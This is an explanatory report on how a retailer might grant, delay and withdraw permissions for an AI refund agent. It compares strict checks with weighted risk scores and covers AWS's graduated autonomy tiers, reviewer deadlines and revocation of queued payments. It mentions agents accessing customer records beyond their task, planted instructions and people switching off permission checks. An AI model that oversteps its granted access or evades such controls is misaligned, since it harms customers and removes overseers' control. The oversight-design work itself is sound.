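Requiring all three conditions does make the retailer refuse more safe agents. Suppose a safe agent meets each condition 90% of the time and an unsafe one 30% of the time, independently. If the retailer required at least two conditions, 97% of safe agents and 22% of unsafe ones would pass. If it requires all three, 73% of safe agents and 3% of unsafe ones pass. The stricter rule is usually better because a safe agent that fails can try again a few weeks later, while an unsafe one that passes starts doing damage.

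In *Trust Is Not a Score*, Zabolotnii (2026) compared the two approaches on file changes a coding agent might make. His strict rule, part of a "Runtime Assurance Contract", blocks an action if any mandatory check fails or has an unknown result. The other rule adds up weighted risk signals and blocks an action only when the total reaches a threshold.

Zabolotnii constructed 174 cases, half of them with a deliberate fault. Of the 87 faulty cases, 63 should have been blocked and 24 sent to a person for review. The score rule, using weights and a threshold from a software vendor's published example, let through 56 of the 63 and all 24 of the others. The strict rule let through none of the 63. It missed seven of the 24 at first, and none after he improved its checks.

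Most of the difference came from the vendor's settings. The three signals had weights of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25, and the threshold was 0.6, so no single signal could stop an action. When Zabolotnii chose the best settings in hindsight, the score rule made the same decision as the strict rule in every case.

He also proves that if every signal is either on or off, and each is sometimes the only one on, the two rules agree in every case if and only if the threshold is no higher than the smallest weight. Any single signal is then enough to refuse, so the score is equivalent to an "and" rule. For the two rules to agree, the retailer would have to lower its threshold from 50 points to 30, which would make the points unnecessary.

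The strict rule did less well in a second test, for which an OpenAI coding model wrote 124 new cases without seeing the checks. The rule let through 35 of the 79 faulty cases, and the tuned score rule let through the same 35. Zabolotnii attributes 19 of them to the test set-up, to dummy passwords that the scanner ignores on purpose, and to faults outside the checks' scope. The other 16 are about a quarter of the 62 faulty cases that the checks should have caught. Neither rule can act on a fault that no check detects, so the retailer still needs good monitoring.

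The study used only synthetic cases and no deployed system. Zabolotnii wrote both the checks and the first set of cases, and he did not measure what wrongful refusals would cost a business. In another simulated test, a separately written program with the same policy did just as well as his. The study is a good reason not to average the conditions, but it can't be used to estimate how many bad expansions the retailer would avoid.

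A score can still show whether an agent is improving. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (Bousetouane, 2026) combines four ratings into one readiness score, but caps the score below the passing level if there is a critical fault or required evidence is missing. Bousetouane's company makes the tool that calculates the score. The retailer could use a similar score to choose which agent to review first, and keep the "and" rule for deciding on permissions.

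### Amazon's graduated autonomy

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, relies more heavily on a score. Its *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy* describes four tiers, and every new agent starts at the lowest, even if it did well in tests.

| Tier | Score | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| Probation | 0 to 40 | Read and list only |
| Supervised | 41 to 70 | Write as well, with a person approving high-risk actions |
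| Trusted | 71 to 90 | Execute and modify, with people reviewing anomalies |
| Autonomous | 91 to 100 | Everything, with an audit afterwards |

The score covers the agent's latest 50 actions. Accuracy makes up 25% of the score; safety, consistency and compliance make up 20% each; and efficiency makes up 15%. To move up, an agent must keep its score above the promotion level for the whole 50-action window. An agent moves down immediately if its safety rating falls below a separate minimum or if the system detects an attempt to plant instructions.

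Promotion requires a score five points above the bottom of the next tier. The Trusted tier starts at 71, so an agent needs 76 to become Trusted but keeps that status until its score falls to 71. Without this margin, an agent whose score wavered between 70 and 72 would keep gaining and losing permissions.

An agent must meet the separate safety minimum as well as the required overall score. An agent with 50 for safety and 100 for everything else would have an overall score of 90, at the top of the Trusted range. Only the safety minimum could disqualify it, and AWS doesn't say what that minimum is.

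If each refund task counted as one action, the refund agent would complete 50 in about four hours. An agent that causes an incident once in 500 tasks has about a 90% chance of completing 50 tasks without one, but only a 2% chance of completing a week's 2,000 without one. Four hours also wouldn't cover a weekend and might not cover a night shift. An agent that does ten tasks a week, however, would take five weeks to complete 50 actions, so AWS's trigger would be slower than a seven-day wait.

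The AWS post doesn't describe an independent review before promotion, and it reports no results from organisations that have used the design. It also promotes AWS services. But a short window works well for demotion, because a decline in the agent's performance shows up in it quickly. The retailer could withdraw permissions based on the last 50 tasks, and expand them only after the full trial and the review.

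### What each result leads to

| Result | Decision | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| At least seven clean days, enough tasks and a favourable review | Expand | The retailer grants exactly the step the reviewers approved |
| Seven clean days but too few tasks | Wait | The count continues until the agent reaches its minimum exposure |
| Serious or repeated near misses | Wait | Someone finds the cause, and the clock resumes or returns to zero |
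| A safety-breach incident | Refuse | The team repairs the cause and starts again, and the retailer reconsiders the current permissions |
| A late review | Wait | The board sets a new date or appoints another reviewer |
| A divided review | Wait | A third person examines the disputed point, or the team asks for less |

An agent that has done too few tasks to be judged hasn't failed, so its days without incidents still count. An incident may require withdrawing existing permissions as well as refusing new ones. If the agent has been opening records of customers unrelated to the refunds it is drafting, refusing it permission to issue refunds won't stop it from opening more of those records.

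### Late and divided reviews

If the reviewers miss their deadline, their silence must not count as approval. They may be ill, busy or halfway through the logs. If silence did count, the team could improve its chances of approval by submitting a huge file just before a holiday, and a reviewer with doubts could avoid an argument by letting the deadline pass.

Some software already works this way. AWS's *Add a manual approval action to a stage* describes a tool that holds a software release until someone approves it. If nobody responds within seven days, the tool treats the approval as failed and stops the release.

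US drug trials have the opposite default. Under the US Code of Federal Regulations' *General requirements for use of an investigational new drug* (2011), an application to test a new drug on people takes effect after 30 days unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) puts the trial on hold, so a slow regulator can't block research by doing nothing. The FDA has defended its hold procedures as suited to a process that gives reviewers little time. But it employs specialists to read these applications, while the retailer's auditor and warehouse engineer have other jobs.

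The team still needs protection from reviewers who never finish. The retailer could give them ten working days, after which the board has to appoint a replacement. Until the reviewers decide, the agent keeps its current permissions, and any incident counts against it. If the model changes before then, the retailer's restart rules apply.

If one reviewer approves and the other refuses, the condition isn't met. Both should write down what they disagree about, because the disagreement may be narrow. If the engineer worries only about refunds above $15, the team could request a $15 limit, which both reviewers might accept.

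### Expiry and emergency exceptions

When a permission expires, the reviewers should base any renewal on the agent's live refunds, not on the drafts used to justify granting it.

The retailer needs to set limits on emergency exceptions before any emergency. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) gives a model from ordinary software. If a service has too many errors in four weeks, the team stops releasing all changes except security fixes and the most urgent repairs until the service recovers. Both exceptions are for repairs, so a team can't use them to release a new feature. If people disagree about the policy, the chief technology officer decides.

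The retailer should let engineers narrow the agent's permissions or fix a security fault at any time, and restart the incident-free week afterwards if necessary. Emergency expansions are much riskier. Suppose one model of kettle catches fire in several homes and 3,000 customers want refunds in two days. The board could let the agent refund that model at its exact price for 48 hours. The payment service would then remove the permission automatically. The auditor would examine the payments that week, and the two days wouldn't count towards any later expansion.

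### Withdrawing a permission

Expanding permissions requires a trial and two reviewers, but one employee on duty should be able to withdraw a permission. Withdrawing one over a false alarm means employees spend a few hours approving small refunds, whereas each hour of delay during a real problem can mean more wrong payments. Weber and Taneja have the system reduce an agent's autonomy automatically when its work gets worse. To regain it, the agent must meet the promotion conditions again and receive a new human authorisation.

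An incident is only one possible reason to withdraw a permission. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) proposes official certificates for AI systems, which an authority could suspend if the evidence proved wrong or incomplete, if the system changed beyond its approved scope, or if regulators changed their thresholds. If the retailer discovers that its alarm for the refund agent was off for two days of the trial, it should withdraw the agent's permission even if nobody has found a wrong payment.

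*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out that revoking an agent's credential does not cancel a request it has already submitted. If a payment timed out, revocation stops the agent from trying again but doesn't show whether the first attempt went through. It also doesn't erase customer information that the agent has already copied elsewhere.

With a 24-hour hold and a $1,000 daily limit, roughly $1,000 in refunds could be waiting when an employee withdraws the permission. The payment service should therefore check the agent's permission again just before it sends the money. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* proposes giving the permissions a version number for this check. If a trading agent queues an order under version 41 and its permissions are reduced before the order goes out, the system moves to version 42 and rejects the old order.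 The test used only a simulated broker, but the retailer could apply the same check to its queue. Employees would then examine the waiting refunds and send the correct ones themselves.

A company can restore an agent's permissions in parts. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company soon restored a limited way to run code, then decided separately for each kind of work whether it could resume. About five weeks after the break-in, a significant number of workloads were still paused. The retailer could similarly restore refunds by card first and keep gift cards paused until it understands the fault.

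### The costs of waiting

A slow decision delays the benefits of expanding permissions. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged that restricting its model Astra would leave some agencies and businesses unable to use it for legitimate security work. Fortune (2026) adds that the release was already some weeks late because of further safety work and the pause after the break-in.

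For the refund agent, the cost of waiting depends on the refund limit being considered. Suppose an employee takes three minutes to approve a refund, 40 refunds a week are for $25 or less, and 1,200 are for $200 or less. If the permission is delayed by a week, employees spend two hours approving refunds under the $25 limit, or 60 hours under the $200 limit. At $20 an hour, that is $40 or $1,200.

The retailer can compare this with the harm a longer trial might prevent. Nine misdirected refunds a week at the $200 limit would cost at most $1,800, or $7,200 if nobody noticed for four weeks. On money alone, an extra week of trial is worth $1,200 if it has at least a one-in-six chance of revealing such a fault. The retailer may be right to stop the trial once further weeks are unlikely to reveal a fault. This calculation excludes harm to customers' privacy, which would justify a longer wait.

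Competition makes delay harder to accept. In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both slowing some releases or work, but neither was stopping. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* doubted that OpenAI's caution would survive commercial pressure, but OpenAI did later hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. A retailer will feel the same pressure on a smaller scale when a rival advertises instant refunds, so its board should set the rule before that happens.

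Employees may also bypass controls that slow them down. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 25% of interactive sessions with its coding agent start with permission checks switched off. The retailer's employees can't switch off a limit in the payment service, but they could approve drafts in bulk or lend the agent their own login. Deciding quickly on small expansions of the agent's permissions would give them less reason to.

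Keeping the agent at the lower permission level can also be unsafe, because it depends on people who may stop paying attention. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with the coding agent, then replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

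Anthropic sells the product and was explaining why it made the automated check the default. The testers also worked in an artificial environment, where they had less to lose than on their own projects. Even so, the result is a serious objection to treating human approval as the safe default. If the retailer's employees were equally inattentive, they caught nine of about 66 misdirected drafts.

GitLab, which sells software development tools, warns that a checkpoint where nobody really checks is worse than none because it creates false confidence. It also advises companies to ask why an agent that has met the standard doesn't have more autonomy. Both points are reasonable, but approvers' fatigue doesn't justify removing approval without replacing it. Weber and Taneja recommend occasionally planting cases to test whether reviewers are paying attention. If the retailer's employees miss many of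 these, the retailer could add an automated check and send employees only the doubtful drafts. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

### Longer and shorter periods

The waiting period should depend on the permission, because seven days is too long for some and too short for others. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes standing permissions for routine, reversible tasks that do little harm, and stricter permissions that adapt to the risk in fields such as healthcare. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) recommends stricter reliability requirements for more autonomous agents, because a person who reviews each output of a less autonomous agent can catch its errors. The Cloud Security Alliance raises its minimum waiting period from two weeks to four and then eight as an agent moves up the Alliance's levels.

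The retailer could use the following minimums, in addition to its exposure requirement.

| Power | Example | Minimum clean period |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial and reversible | Reading a new section of the product catalogue | One day |
| Reversible | Correcting a delivery address | Seven days |
| Hard to reverse, with a low limit | Refunds of up to $25 | Seven days |
| Hard to reverse, with a higher limit | Refunds of up to $200 | Four weeks of smaller live refunds |
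| Irreversible and severe | Deleting the customer database | None, because the agent never gets this power |

A single trial period for all permissions would be simpler and harder to argue about. If there are several, a team will try to describe its request as trivial to get a shorter trial, so the reviewers should maintain the list of trivial powers. The retailer's policy should also state that a one-day trial is an exception to the seven-day rule.

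The extra time before the $200 limit is useful only if the agent spends it issuing smaller refunds, not just drafting more.

### The decision on the refund agent

The agent misdirected nine drafts in the retailer's first drafting week, so the team rewrote its instructions and improved the alarm on customer records. A new trial began on 16 September 2026. The retailer would tolerate one incident in 2,000 tasks. This is the invented record of its decision on the $25 step.

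| Entry | Record |
|---|---|
| Date | 23 October 2026 |
| Request | Issue refunds of up to $25 a case and $1,000 a day without approval |
| Configuration | The version in the attached file, unchanged since 16 September |
| Earlier attempt | 7 to 13 September: nine drafts would have paid someone other than the buyer |
| Observation period | 16 September to 12 October: 27 days and 7,714 tasks, then five days for late complaints |
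| Safety-breach incidents | None found |
| Near misses | One: the database refused a request for another customer's record, and the agent asked an employee for help |
| Lowest detection rate | 85%, for improper access to records, which requires 7,059 clean tasks |
| Tests | The agent handled all 40 staged attacks correctly and stopped within nine minutes on a night shift |
| Not covered | Holiday returns; payments that time out at a real bank |
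| Reviewers | The auditor approves. The engineer approves if the permission ends before the holiday sales |
| Decision | Expand on 26 October, with a 24-hour hold on every refund |
| Expiry | 20 November, when the agent returns to drafting unless both reviewers renew |
| Immediate withdrawal | Any payment to the wrong person or above a limit, any failure of the alarms, or any change of model |
| Next step | The team may request the $75 limit after 100 live refunds without an incident |

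The agent had completed seven days without a safety incident by 22 September. Waiting for enough tasks, for late complaints and for the review added almost five weeks, which took up about nine hours of employees' time. The review took about 56 hours, while the new permission saves only two hours a week. The retailer can justify the time spent on the review only if the $25 step leads towards the $200 limit, which would save 60 hours a week.
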